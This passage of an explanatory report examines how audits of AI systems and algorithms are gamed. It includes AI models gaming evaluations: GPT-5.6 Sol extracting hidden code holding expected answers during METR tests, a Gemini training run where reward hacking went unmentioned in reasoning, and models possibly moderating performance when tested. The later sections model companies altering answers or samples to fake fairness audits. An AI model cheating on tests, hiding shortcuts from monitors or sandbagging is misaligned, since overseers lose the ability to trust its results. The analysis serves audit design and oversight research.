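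Meta said that it experiments with many customised versions and that this one, optimised for chat, also did well on LMArena. Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained its models on test questions. His denial does not address the main complaint, because a developer can tune a model to the style that voters like without seeing their questions, and the resulting score is still a poor guide to a different version. Meta's announcement used the word "experimental", which partly disclosed the difference, but a reader could easily have taken 1,417 as the score of the model Meta had released.

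The Decoder warned that the differences between LMArena scores were often marginal. Epoch AI's page *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many benchmarks, placed the released model 15th of the 101 it was tracking at the time. Maverick was probably better than its 32nd place on LMArena suggested, though not nearly as good as its first ranking there suggested.

The effective way to correct the first ranking was to score the version of Maverick that Meta had released, which LMArena did. Users preferred the customised version's answers, so more votes would have tended to confirm its score, and a "provisional" label would have expired with the score almost unchanged. LMArena also said it would update its policies so that evaluations were fair and reproducible. Later that month, Singh and colleagues still found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one the public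 could use.

### What outside testers receive before a release

A similar mismatch can arise even when nobody has tuned a model for the test. Outside safety testers often start before the developer has finished the model, so they receive a checkpoint that the public never gets. miclchen used an AI model to collect what developers and testers had published about this access, then checked samples of the results. The first five rows of the table come from that list, and the last comes from METR's own report.

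| Model | Outside tester | What the tester received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, released February 2025 | METR | An earlier checkpoint, for 7 days |
| GPT-5, released August 2025 | METR | A first checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | An "early snapshot" a week before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints, 12 and 10 days before release |
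| GPT-5.5, released April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, tested over 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's report of June 2026 | METR | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version |

A developer may keep training a model after giving testers a checkpoint. The testers' results will overstate the released model's risk if the later training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests more often, and may understate the risk if the training makes it more capable. Describing the tested model as "an earlier checkpoint" tells readers that it differed from the released one, but not by how much or in which direction. When OpenAI called a GPT-5.5 checkpoint "representative", it gave an opinion about the size of the difference. It could have supported that opinion by running some of the testers' questions on both versions and publishing both sets of scores.

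Switching checkpoints also takes up testers' time, which is often short. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received its second checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

Companies sometimes deliberately give testers a version with different safeguards from the one users will get. If a model refuses to answer a question about making a weapon, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly, so measuring dangerous abilities requires a version that refuses less. The "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably such a version. Testers who want to measure how well the safeguards work need the ones that users will face. Both tests are legitimate, as long as the report does not present a result from one version as a finding about the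 other.

METR had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol but could not produce a firm estimate of its time horizon because the model cheated so often. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating (such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer) as failure, about 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The choice of scoring rule probably affected the result more than a late change to the checkpoint would have.

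METR also depends on developers for facts that it cannot test. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also shared reports of incidents inside the company. METR did not change its conclusions when OpenAI reviewed the report, but it noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion based on confidential information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

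### When training removes the warning sign

METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. Like many recent models, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI had avoided training it on the content of that reasoning. METR warned that if future models showed much less visible misbehaviour, they might only have learned to evade detection.

Google has published figures on how this can happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task as its designers intended. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives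 the details.

During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have reported a large improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts on a batch of tasks at the start, without mentioning 11 of them. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them, it would have taken 126 on the same batch at the end, without mentioning 46. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model's use of those words therefore fell much faster than the number of shortcuts it mentioned, perhaps because it discussed each one more briefly or in other words.

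Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence is limited because Google analysed existing runs instead of designing an experiment. The penalty may not explain why shortcuts became more common, since training rewards any shortcut that works.

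Meta's staff deliberately removed the scam ads that Japanese officials were likely to find. Google's engineers were not trying to hide a problem, but when they suppressed a sign of one, the sign became less common while the behaviour behind it became more common. They could discover this only because they also measured the solutions themselves. Dragan and Popa cite this result as a reason Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

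A model can also behave differently in a test when the company has changed nothing. Forkast, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned openly about tests and how they are scored more often than GPT-5.5 did. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance in evaluations. Auditors and users get the same version, and the developer may not know that it acts differently for them. Comparing version numbers would therefore reveal nothing, as with Volkswagen's cars, but a model can behave this way without an engineer having programmed it to. Before GPT-5's release, METR used an automated review of the model's reasoning to help conclude that it was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Such a review is much less informative if training has taught the model to leave thoughts about tests or underperforming out of its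 reasoning.

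## Mathematical models: when alteration pays and how much an audit can miss

The cases so far show several ways to change an audit's result, but they don't show when a company has reason to use them or how large the resulting error can get. Economists have studied the incentive by comparing the cost of altering a system for the audit with the cost of fixing it. Computer scientists have mostly ignored costs and calculated how much the deployed system could differ from the one that passed the audit.

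### When alteration pays

Suppose a company would fail its next audit. It can repair its system permanently, at a cost of $R$ a year, or change it only around the audit, at a cost of $T$. If it then changes the system back, someone finds out with probability $q$, and the company pays a penalty $F$, which includes any business it loses. If the company cares only about money, and failing the audit would cost it more than either option, the temporary change pays when

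$$R > T + qF, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q < \frac{R-T}{F}.$$

A lender that would lose $1 million a year by permanently approving more applicants from a disadvantaged group would lose only about $83,000 by doing so just in the month of the audit. If the penalty is $5 million, the temporary change pays as long as the chance of detection is below 18%. An audit-only change costs almost nothing, so it pays as long as that chance is below 20%. The table varies one term at a time.

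| Situation | Temporary change pays below | Audit-only change pays below |
|---|---|---|
| One audit a year, $5 million penalty | 18% | 20% |
| Penalty of $10 million | 9% | 10% |
| Lasting repair costs $500,000 | 9% | 10% |
| Four audits a year | 13% | 20% |
| An audit every month | Never pays | 20% |

Frequent audits make a temporary change more expensive because the lender has to keep it in place for longer. They don't affect the cost of an audit-only change, although they may raise the chance of detecting one.

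Making the repair cheaper works as well as raising the penalty, and it may be easier than it sounds. Upstart's monitor found what was probably a workable alternative model with smaller disparities. If a fairer model is just as profitable, the company only has to pay for finding and installing it, and has little reason to fake anything.

How large the penalty must be depends on what compliance costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example based on Indian data protection law. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, and a violation exposes it to a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. With a 15% chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes, the expected cost of a violation is 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying. Even with a 3% chance, the expected cost of a violation would slightly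 exceed the cost of complying. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

That conclusion depends on the illustrative compliance cost. If compliance cost more than 3.5 billion rupees, it would not be worthwhile even if detection were certain. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, much more than many fixed fines. Taiwan's threatened fine worked because it applied to each scam ad and so grew with the size of the problem.

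A company that gets caught may also have to make the repair it avoided. In the mathematical model in *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), companies must remove certain data's influence from a trained AI model. A company that fails an inspection pays a fine and also loses whatever performance proper removal takes away. If the lender had to pay for a year's repair on top of the $5 million, its limit for a temporary change would fall from 18% to 15%.

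### Companies can lower the chance of detection

The condition treats $q$ as fixed, but a company can often influence it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models an AI vendor that chooses both how much to reduce harm and how easy its system is to audit. The regulator can impose a penalty only if it has usable evidence, and a less auditable system produces less of it. A larger fine therefore gives the vendor a reason to reduce harm but also a reason to make its system harder to audit. Buyers can limit the second response by requiring a minimum level of auditability, and independent audits can supply evidence the vendor does not control.

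Economists noticed this problem long before AI audits. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms had made themselves harder for environmental inspectors to check. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* summarises Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a regulator can save money by inspecting rarely and setting the highest possible fines. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught.

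Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, find that more auditing deters some violators but leads the rest to hide their violations better. The share of remaining violators that the auditor catches can therefore fall. Suppose 60 companies alter their systems for an audit and the auditor catches 30% of them, or 18. After the auditor doubles its effort, only 30 companies alter their systems, but they hide it better and the auditor catches 20%, or 6. The auditor's record looks worse, although the number of companies that go uncaught has fallen from 42 to 24.

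Gans and Holden model how AI agents, rather than companies, hide misconduct, but they note that the mechanisms also apply to people. In their model, rare audits can deter everyone if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, nobody can learn in advance when an audit will happen, and the penalty can be as large as necessary. If violators can erase the evidence for less than they gain, no penalty or amount of auditing will deter all of them. When a company changes a system only for an audit, it usually controls the evidence.

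*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a figure about its own system in each of 12 periods, some of which an auditor checks. A company that knows which periods will be checked can report honestly in those and exaggerate in all the others without being caught. If the auditor instead picks four periods at random and keeps them secret, there are 495 possible choices, and only one misses all eight periods in which the company exaggerates. A company that exaggerated just once would still escape detection two times out of three.

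A company can also base its report on so few cases that the auditor can't contradict it. The simulated auditor allows for sampling error. When the reported rate is 40%, the allowance is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 cases but almost 10 points for 100, so the auditor would flag a 5-point exaggeration only in the larger sample. Burnat and Davidson test a minimum sample size as one remedy. Their simulation doesn't include the company's costs or profits, so it shows which tricks work against which audit rules, but not which ones a company would find worthwhile.

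### A company that switches models after the audit

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines how wrong an audit can be, which the incentive condition doesn't cover. In its hypothetical scenario, a company answers every audit question with its real model and then replaces the model. The company may deploy any model that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could detect any other replacement by repeating them. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses, such as a formula that adds up weighted factors, but not which particular model.

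Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models of that type, $h^*$ the audited model and $S$ the audit set. Write $\mathcal{H}(h^*,S)$ for the models in $\mathcal{H}$ that agree with $h^*$ on every case in $S$. These are the models the company can still switch to. If $\mu(h)$ is the demographic parity gap of model $h$ and $\hat\mu$ is the auditor's estimate, the audit is manipulation-proof with margin $\epsilon$ when

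$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}(h^*,S)} |\mu(h) - \hat\mu| \le \epsilon.$$

In other words, the estimate stays within $\epsilon$ of the true gap whichever of these models the company deploys.

An audit can measure the current model accurately and still fail this test. Here is an example from Yan and Zhang, with numbers added. Suppose the company refuses everyone in one group, whatever model it uses, and the other group has 200 members. The auditor asks about 100 of them, chosen at random, and finds 50 approvals. The estimated gap in approval rates, 50 percentage points, is probably within 10 points of the truth. But if the company's type of model is flexible enough, the company can switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 people and either refuses or approves all of the other 100. The gap could then be anything from 25 to 75 points.

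Knowing the type of model can help an auditor a lot. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some cut-off between 1 and 1,000. The auditor asks about a score of 500, then about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. This finds the cut-off in about ten questions, after which the lender can't change any decision without contradicting a recorded answer. If the lender could use any rule at all, the auditor would learn only the decisions for the ten scores it asked about.

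Yan and Zhang's best method extends this halving to other types of model. At each step it picks the question that leaves the fewest still to ask if the answer is as unhelpful as possible. No other method without random choices needs fewer questions in the worst case, but calculating which question to pick is impractical for realistic models. They also propose a randomised method that needs somewhat more questions. This method still requires the auditor to train many models similar to the company's, which is expensive when the models are large.

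### Why clever questions stop helping

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that choosing questions carefully gives an auditor no advantage when the company's models are flexible enough to follow any rule.

The gap can run from 100 points in favour of one group to 100 points in favour of the other, so before the audit its possible range is 200 points wide, or 2 if written as a fraction. If the company can use any rule, the range that remains after the audit is

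$$2 - \big(P(X \in S \mid A=1) + P(X \in S \mid A=0)\big),$$

which is 2 minus the share of each group that the auditor checked. With two groups of 500 and 50 people checked in each, the range is $2 - 0.1 - 0.1 = 1.8$, or 180 points.

This result depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, not on which people they are or what answers the auditor gets. A random sample with the same number of people from each group therefore does equally well. If a lender uses a cut-off and approves a score of 500, it must also approve a score of 600, but if it can follow any rule, the auditor can't infer anything about other applicants from one approval.

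Random sampling measures the audited model accurately, but no way of choosing questions can stop the company from switching models afterward. Limiting how much a switch could change the results takes far more checks than measuring the audited model. A random sample of 400 people gives a useful estimate whether the lender has 1,000 applicants or a million. But if the groups are of equal size and the auditor checks 200 people in each, the possible range of the gap between the groups after a switch is 120 points for the small lender and almost the full 200 for the large one.

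No real model can follow every possible rule, so Godinot and colleagues also examined a toy model that memorises the decisions for some cases and refuses all others. When the model could memorise 500 of 1,000 cases, even the best possible set of 300 questions left a range of about 100 points. The more the model could memorise, the less the best questions improved on random ones. With 100 questions, the advantage disappeared once the model could memorise more than about 700 cases.

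### How far the gap can rise

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company can always widen the gap after an audit of a given size. Group 0 is the group the company wants to favour, and group 1 is the other. To widen the gap, the company can approve people in group 0 whom the audited model refused, and refuse people in group 1 whom it approved. $N$ is the total number of such people.

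Each switched decision in group 0 raises the gap by $1/s_0$, where $s_0$ is the size of that group, and each one in group 1 raises it by $1/s_1$. Every switch therefore adds at least $1/s_{\max}$, where $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. Each audited case prevents at most one switch, so an audit of $B$ cases leaves at least $N-B$ of them. The company can therefore raise the gap by at least

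$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},$$

or by zero if $B$ is larger than $N$.

If two groups of 500 people each have 200 approvals, the gap between their approval rates is zero. The company can approve 300 more people in group 0 and refuse 200 in group 1, so $N = 500$. If the auditor checks 100 cases, the largest possible rise in the gap is at least $(500-100)/500 = 0.8$, so a system that passed the audit with no gap could afterward have a gap of 80 percentage points.

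Even this figure assumes that the auditor knows which group the company will favour and uses all 100 checks on decisions the company would want to switch. Such an audit set would be useless for measuring the gap, because it would contain only refused people from group 0 and approved people from group 1, and the gap would appear to be 100 points against group 0. A representative sample of 50 people from each group would contain about 30 refused people from group 0 and 20 approved people from group 1, so it would block only about 50 switches and allow a rise of 0.9. Verma and colleagues derive a separate bound for balanced audit sets that must also measure the gap accurately, and it is also 0.9 if the measurement must be exact.

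The bound is consistent with the earlier result that the choice of questions doesn't change the width of the range. With the well-informed auditor, the gap can reach at most 80 points in favour of group 0, but the company can still create one of 100 points in favour of group 1. The representative sample limits the gap to about 90 points in each direction, so the range is 180 points wide in both cases.

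Verma and colleagues describe their bound as exact when the groups are the same size, but this is true only if the company can't reverse which group it favours. If it can, the gap in this example could still be 90 points or more, whichever 100 cases the auditor checks. To keep the possible gap within 5 points in either direction, the auditor would have to check 950 of the 1,000 people.

### What the switch would cost the company

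These calculations assume the company wants the largest possible gap and ignores accuracy and profit. To create the 80-point gap, it might have to approve 240 people its own model rated as bad risks and refuse 160 it rated as good ones. If a good loan earns $300 and a bad one loses $500, the company would go from making $120,000 on its original 400 loans to losing $48,000. Few lenders would probably accept a change that large in order to discriminate.

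A company is more likely to want its old, profitable model back. The lender in the earlier example approves 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 400 of 1,000 in the other. For the audit, it uses a model that approves 30 more of the 200 people checked in the second group, which cuts the measured gap from 20 points to 5. Afterwards, the lender keeps those 30 approvals to avoid contradicting its recorded answers, and returns to its old policy for everyone else. It now approves 430 people in the second group, so the actual gap is 17 points. The audit is wrong by 12 points, which is serious but far less than 80.

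For several audit sets, Verma and colleagues trained the most biased logistic regression models (a simple statistical method) and small neural networks they could find that still agreed with every audited answer. The gap always rose by less than the formula gives for an unrestricted company. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, logistic regression could hardly deviate once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. The choice of questions does matter for less flexible models, since concentrating on cases where the model's prediction was least certain limited deviation more than random selection did.

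A company may be able to avoid this protection by choosing a more flexible type of model. Godinot and colleagues tried 500 combinations of settings for four types of model on three datasets and audited 10% of each dataset. The settings that predicted best mostly left little room for manipulation, especially on the two larger datasets. But choosing the settings that left the most room usually reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They conclude that a company can evade an audit with little loss of accuracy.

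The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It compared the most accurate model under each choice of settings, so it measured how much accuracy a company loses by choosing a flexible type of model, not how much it loses by using that flexibility to widen the gap. Like the lender with the 17-point gap, a company could lose little accuracy by keeping the option of returning to an accurate but unfair model. The experiment gives no evidence that a company could produce an 80-point gap with so little loss.

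### Updates that keep the audited gap

Manipulation-proofness can also be too strict for honest companies. Once an auditor has found a lender's cut-off with ten questions, the lender can't move it without contradicting an answer, even if it no longer makes sense because the economy has changed. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, therefore ask which updates would leave the audited property unchanged.

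In their approach, the company tells the auditor what type of model it plans to use next, but the auditor doesn't need to know the current type. The auditor estimates the current gap from a sample of the company's decisions, then looks for models of the new type that have the same gap within a margin $\epsilon$. Ajarra and Basu call the set of all such models the prospect class. The auditor must find one of these models in "weak" auditing and all of them in "strong" auditing.

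Suppose a lender has a gap of 5 points and updates its model. In each group, the new model approves 50 people whom the old one refused and refuses 50 whom the old one approved, so the gap stays at 5 points. Ajarra and Basu would accept this update, although it might contradict many recorded answers, but they would reject the switch that raised the gap from 5 points to 17 without contradicting any.

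The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how many different ways the new type of model can treat the two groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the SP dimension (SP stands for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). For weak auditing, the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension and to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin $\epsilon$ requires about four times as many cases.

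The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how flexible a type of model is, because patterns that produce the same gap between the groups are counted only once. For example, a straight line can separate three points into approved and refused in eight ways. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, Ajarra and Basu count only five of these as different. Auditing the gap can therefore take less information than learning the whole model. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible. Models in use have a finite VC dimension, but it can be very large.

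Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and on a dataset of student grades. The original model was a logistic regression, and its replacement was a neural network or a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). With 1,000 labelled cases, the error in the estimated gap was about 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data. They write that the error stayed below their tolerance of 0.5 points, but their results table contradicts this.

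This approach would suit a case like Upstart's, where the company replaced its model during the monitor's work but had to give notice of significant changes. The auditor could say in advance which replacements would keep the result valid. The approach doesn't protect against a company that describes one type of model and deploys another. Ajarra and Basu also measure only the size of the gap, not its direction, so an update that moved a 5-point disadvantage from one group to the other would count as preserving the gap.

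### Which assumptions drive the pessimism

The largest figures come from assuming that the company can follow any rule and wants the widest possible gap. If its models are less flexible, each recorded answer also restricts its decisions about other people. If it wants to make money, most of the possible switches are not worth making.

The models of switching also assume that nobody tests the system again with new questions. As long as the deployed system still gives the answers recorded in the audit, the company has no chance of getting caught, so the size of the penalty doesn't matter. If the auditor tested the deployed version on 400 new applicants, it would measure the lender's 17-point gap to within about 5 points. The auditor in these models also has no private knowledge of what the answers should be and no hidden audit set or check queries, any of which could rule out some of the company's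 options.

Many real audits instead assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. At one of the lower levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors also assume that the parts they sample are representative. Such an audit can find carelessness and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud or an undisclosed "shadow" system. An 80-point bound is far too pessimistic for a company that makes ordinary mistakes.

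The models of switching can understate how much an audit misses, because they assume that the deployed version gives users the same answers the auditor recorded. A company that changes its system only for the audit breaks that assumption. An auditor who checked all 1,000 people would then calculate that the gap could not rise, even though applicants could face a gap of any size.

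## Simulations of companies that manipulate a fairness audit

Several research teams have simulated a company manipulating an audit, using ordinary models and public data, whereas worst-case bounds assume no limits on a company's models or costs. The researchers train a model that treats two groups differently, alter what an auditor will see, and check whether the auditor would notice. Because they know both the unaltered and altered results, they can measure how much they hid, which outsiders can rarely do with a real company.

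### Altered answers

In the simulations by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the company leaves its model unchanged for users but sends altered answers to the auditor. The auditor has some protection because it knows the correct answers to a set of cases, such as posts that a moderation system should clearly allow. It can therefore judge whether the company's answers are believable as well as whether they are fair.

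Each possible list of answers to the audit can be pictured as a point on a map, where lists that differ in only a few answers lie close together. The lists with no demographic parity gap form a straight line, and the list from a company with a gap lies off that line. To remove the gap while changing as few answers as possible, the company switches to the nearest list on the line. Mathematicians call this projecting the model onto the set of fair models. The auditor draws a circle around the correct answers, with a radius equal to the error it would accept from an honest company. If the company's altered list falls outside the circle, the auditor concludes that the company has manipulated its answers.

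The lender with the 20-point gap can reach the line by changing 40 of its 400 answers from refusal to approval. Suppose its real model gets 60 answers wrong and the auditor accepts up to 80 errors. If all 40 changed answers were correct before, the lender now has 100 errors and the auditor catches it. But if the lender changes the refusals its model was least sure about, half of them may have been wrong. In that case, the changes correct 20 errors and add 20 new ones, so the total stays at 60.

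The lender's task is easier still if the auditor takes its correct answers from a public dataset. The lender can then look them up and change only refusals that were mistakes. If it finds 40 such mistakes in the second group, correcting them removes the gap and cuts its errors from 60 to 20, so its altered answers look more accurate than its honest ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove more generally that a company that knows what the auditor would find believable can always appear both fair and honest, as long as at least one fair list of answers is believable. They conclude that auditors must keep such knowledge private.

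Private knowledge doesn't always help the auditor. If the correct answers have no gap, they lie on the line, so a company that moves towards the line also moves closer to them, and in theory the auditor has no chance of catching it. The auditor does best when the correct answers have a large gap and it tolerates few errors, because a company that reports no gap is then hard to believe. This is a problem for a fairness audit, because a company can also most easily argue in those cases that its gap reflects real differences between applicants.

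The paper also gives a formula for the chance of catching the company, but the printed version has a sign error and can produce probabilities above 1. With the sign corrected, the formula implies that the auditor would catch about 20% of manipulating companies with 100 cases and about 98% with 1,000, if the distance from the correct answers to the line is a tenth of the circle's radius. These rates are probably too high, because the formula assumes that a company's honest answers are equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. With 1,000 answers, almost all the possible lists lie near the circle's edge, so nearly every company in the calculation is already about as inaccurate as the auditor will accept, and a small change pushes it over the limit.

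The experiments gave the auditor less reason for confidence. In one set, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 2018 census records from Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, and compared people recorded as white with everyone else. In the other, they trained a small neural network on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and compared men with women.

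The simulations altered the answers by applying four published methods for repairing unfair models to the audit cases instead of the training data. A company could therefore cheat this way without special tools. The alterations removed 10 to 20 points of the measured gap, and almost all of the methods could remove it entirely.

The researchers then measured how much of the gap a company could hide without exceeding the auditor's error limit, in audits of 100 to 5,000 cases. When the task was to recognise a smile, the amount it could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew. In the other three settings they show, it could hide some of the gap at every audit size. Smiles are easy to judge, so all competent models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit. Lending and hiring are probably more like the other three settings, and a lender's auditor also doesn't know whether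 rejected applicants would have repaid.

In these experiments, the researchers set the error limit at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for the task, which favoured the auditor. An honest company with a slightly worse model could exceed that limit. An auditor who wanted to avoid false accusations would have to set a looser one, and companies could then hide more.

### Altered samples

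A company that supplies the audit data can choose people so that its real decisions about them look fair, but the sample may then look odd in other ways. If a lender picks mostly rich applicants from one group and mostly poor ones from the other, anyone who knows roughly what its applicants earn will be suspicious.

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, worked out how to choose a sample that avoids this. Their method fixes how many approved and refused people to take from each group, then picks individuals so that the sample as a whole is as close as possible to the full data. Closeness is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the total amount that people's characteristics would have to change to turn one dataset into the other.

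The simplest simulation used an imaginary lender with 1,000 applicants, whose incomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender approved people in one group if their income was above 0.5 and people in the other if it was above 0.3, so the groups' approval rates differed by about 20 percentage points. It then published 200 cases in which both groups had approval rates of about 60%. A detector compared the incomes in this sample with those of 200 other people from the same population. Over 100 repetitions, it rejected the sample about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would reject an honest sample.

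The small samples explain much of this success. To reach 60% approvals in the first group, the lender has to raise the share of people with incomes above 0.5 from 50% to 60%, however it selects them. With about 100 people from the group in each dataset, the standard test flags only differences of about 19 points or more. With 1,000 in each, the threshold falls to about 6 points, so the test would usually detect the 10-point change.

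Fukuchi and colleagues also tried the method on real data. From 4,000 records of criminal defendants in Florida, they chose 2,000 that made a risk score look much fairer to Black defendants than it was. They did the same with a model that predicted high incomes from census data. In both cases, the detector could not distinguish the best samples from random ones by their Wasserstein distance from a reference dataset. But the detector compared only people's characteristics and had no access to the company's decisions about the people in the reference dataset. The researchers left out formal tests on several characteristics at once because they found those tests too weak.

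The original method was too slow for large datasets. *Fast Stealthily Biased Sampling Using Sliced Wasserstein Distance* (Yamamoto and Hara, 2025) presents a version that is about ten times faster on them, so an auditor can no longer trust a dataset because it seems too big to manipulate. Companies can also use biased samples to mislead people about why a model made a decision. *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues) demonstrates this on SHAP, a popular method that explains a decision by comparing the person with a background sample. The researchers manipulated the explanations by changing that sample, without changing the model.

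### Which tests detected the altered samples

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* gives the detector much more information. The detector is a supervisory authority that can obtain the company's full dataset, including its decisions, and check whether the sample that the auditor received is representative. The authority runs seven statistical tests. Some compare only people's groups and the decisions about them, and the rest also compare people's other characteristics.

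The researchers trained neural networks on seven datasets, six based on US census data and one consisting of artificial bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. They measured fairness by the ratio of the two groups' rates, as Relman Colfax did, but with a threshold of 0.80. The simulated company tried to submit a sample that would pass all seven tests and have the highest possible ratio. The table gives the best result from any method, for samples of 10% and 20% of the full data.

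| What the model predicts | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Income (newer census data) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Whether a person has moved home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
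| Income (older census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The ratio in the newer income data is 0.67 before manipulation, the same as for the lender with the 20-point gap. The company could draw a sample of 2,000 people from these data that had a ratio of 0.95 and still passed every test, but it could hardly improve the employment result.

Except in the fraud data, the company reached 0.80 only where the true ratio was already fairly close to it. A small change is harder to detect than a large one, which is a problem for auditors because companies just short of a threshold also have the most reason to adjust their results. In the fraud data, the outcome that the ratio compares applies to only about 1% of people, or about 20 in a sample of 2,000, so adding or removing a handful of them changes the ratio a lot and leaves the rest of the sample almost untouched.

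No single test was enough to detect the manipulation. Some of the company's methods created fictitious people by changing real people's characteristics, or changed the recorded group or decision. These methods did well on the Wasserstein distance, but on three datasets another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, exposed every such sample because it becomes infinite when a sample contains a kind of record that never occurs in the full data. In practice, an authority could make a similar check by looking up each submitted person in the company's files. The most successful methods used only real records, and either gave some people a higher chance of selection or swapped one person for another.

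The older sampling method did badly against this detector, which had more information. On the older income data, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, and the highest ratio among them was 0.47. The comparison is a little unfair because Fukuchi and colleagues designed their method to remove the gap completely, not just enough to escape detection. But it suggests their earlier success depended partly on a detector that had no access to the decisions.

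Larger samples helped the authority in every dataset. They also helped with photographs, where the company tried to hide that a model rated people with heavy make-up as attractive much more often than others. The true ratio was about 0.35. When the sample was 10% of the photographs, the company could usually show a ratio of 0.95 or more without detection, but at 20% it never got above 0.70. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* therefore recommends using large samples, combining tests, and not letting the company choose the sample freely.

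The last recommendation is the most important, because the simulated company had many attempts at passing the authority's tests. At each step it drew 100 samples, ran the tests on them itself and kept the best one that passed. It could not have done this if the auditor had drawn the sample, or if the company had not known which tests to expect.

It is simpler for an authority with the full dataset to calculate the true ratio from all the decisions than to test whether the sample is representative. The tests are still useful for showing that the company submitted a misleading sample, which may be an offence in itself. Both approaches fail if the company has falsified the full dataset too.

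### Finding a fair-looking model without deceit

A company can publish a misleading fairness result by trying many models and believing the best result, even if it doesn't alter any answers or choose a convenient sample. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after "p-hacking", in which researchers analyse their data in different ways until something looks statistically significant. The same thing happens when an AI developer publishes the best of many benchmark scores.

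The researchers trained four common types of model on records of 2,754 mortgage applications in Boston, using a standard tool designed to reduce the gap between men and women. They did this ten times, each time training on a random 80% of the data and measuring the gap on the rest. They then repeated the process with 1,000 loan records from Germany. The table compares each model's average gap, in percentage points, with its gap on the split that made logistic regression look best.

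| Type of model | Boston, average of ten splits | Boston, selected split | Germany, average of ten splits | Germany, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

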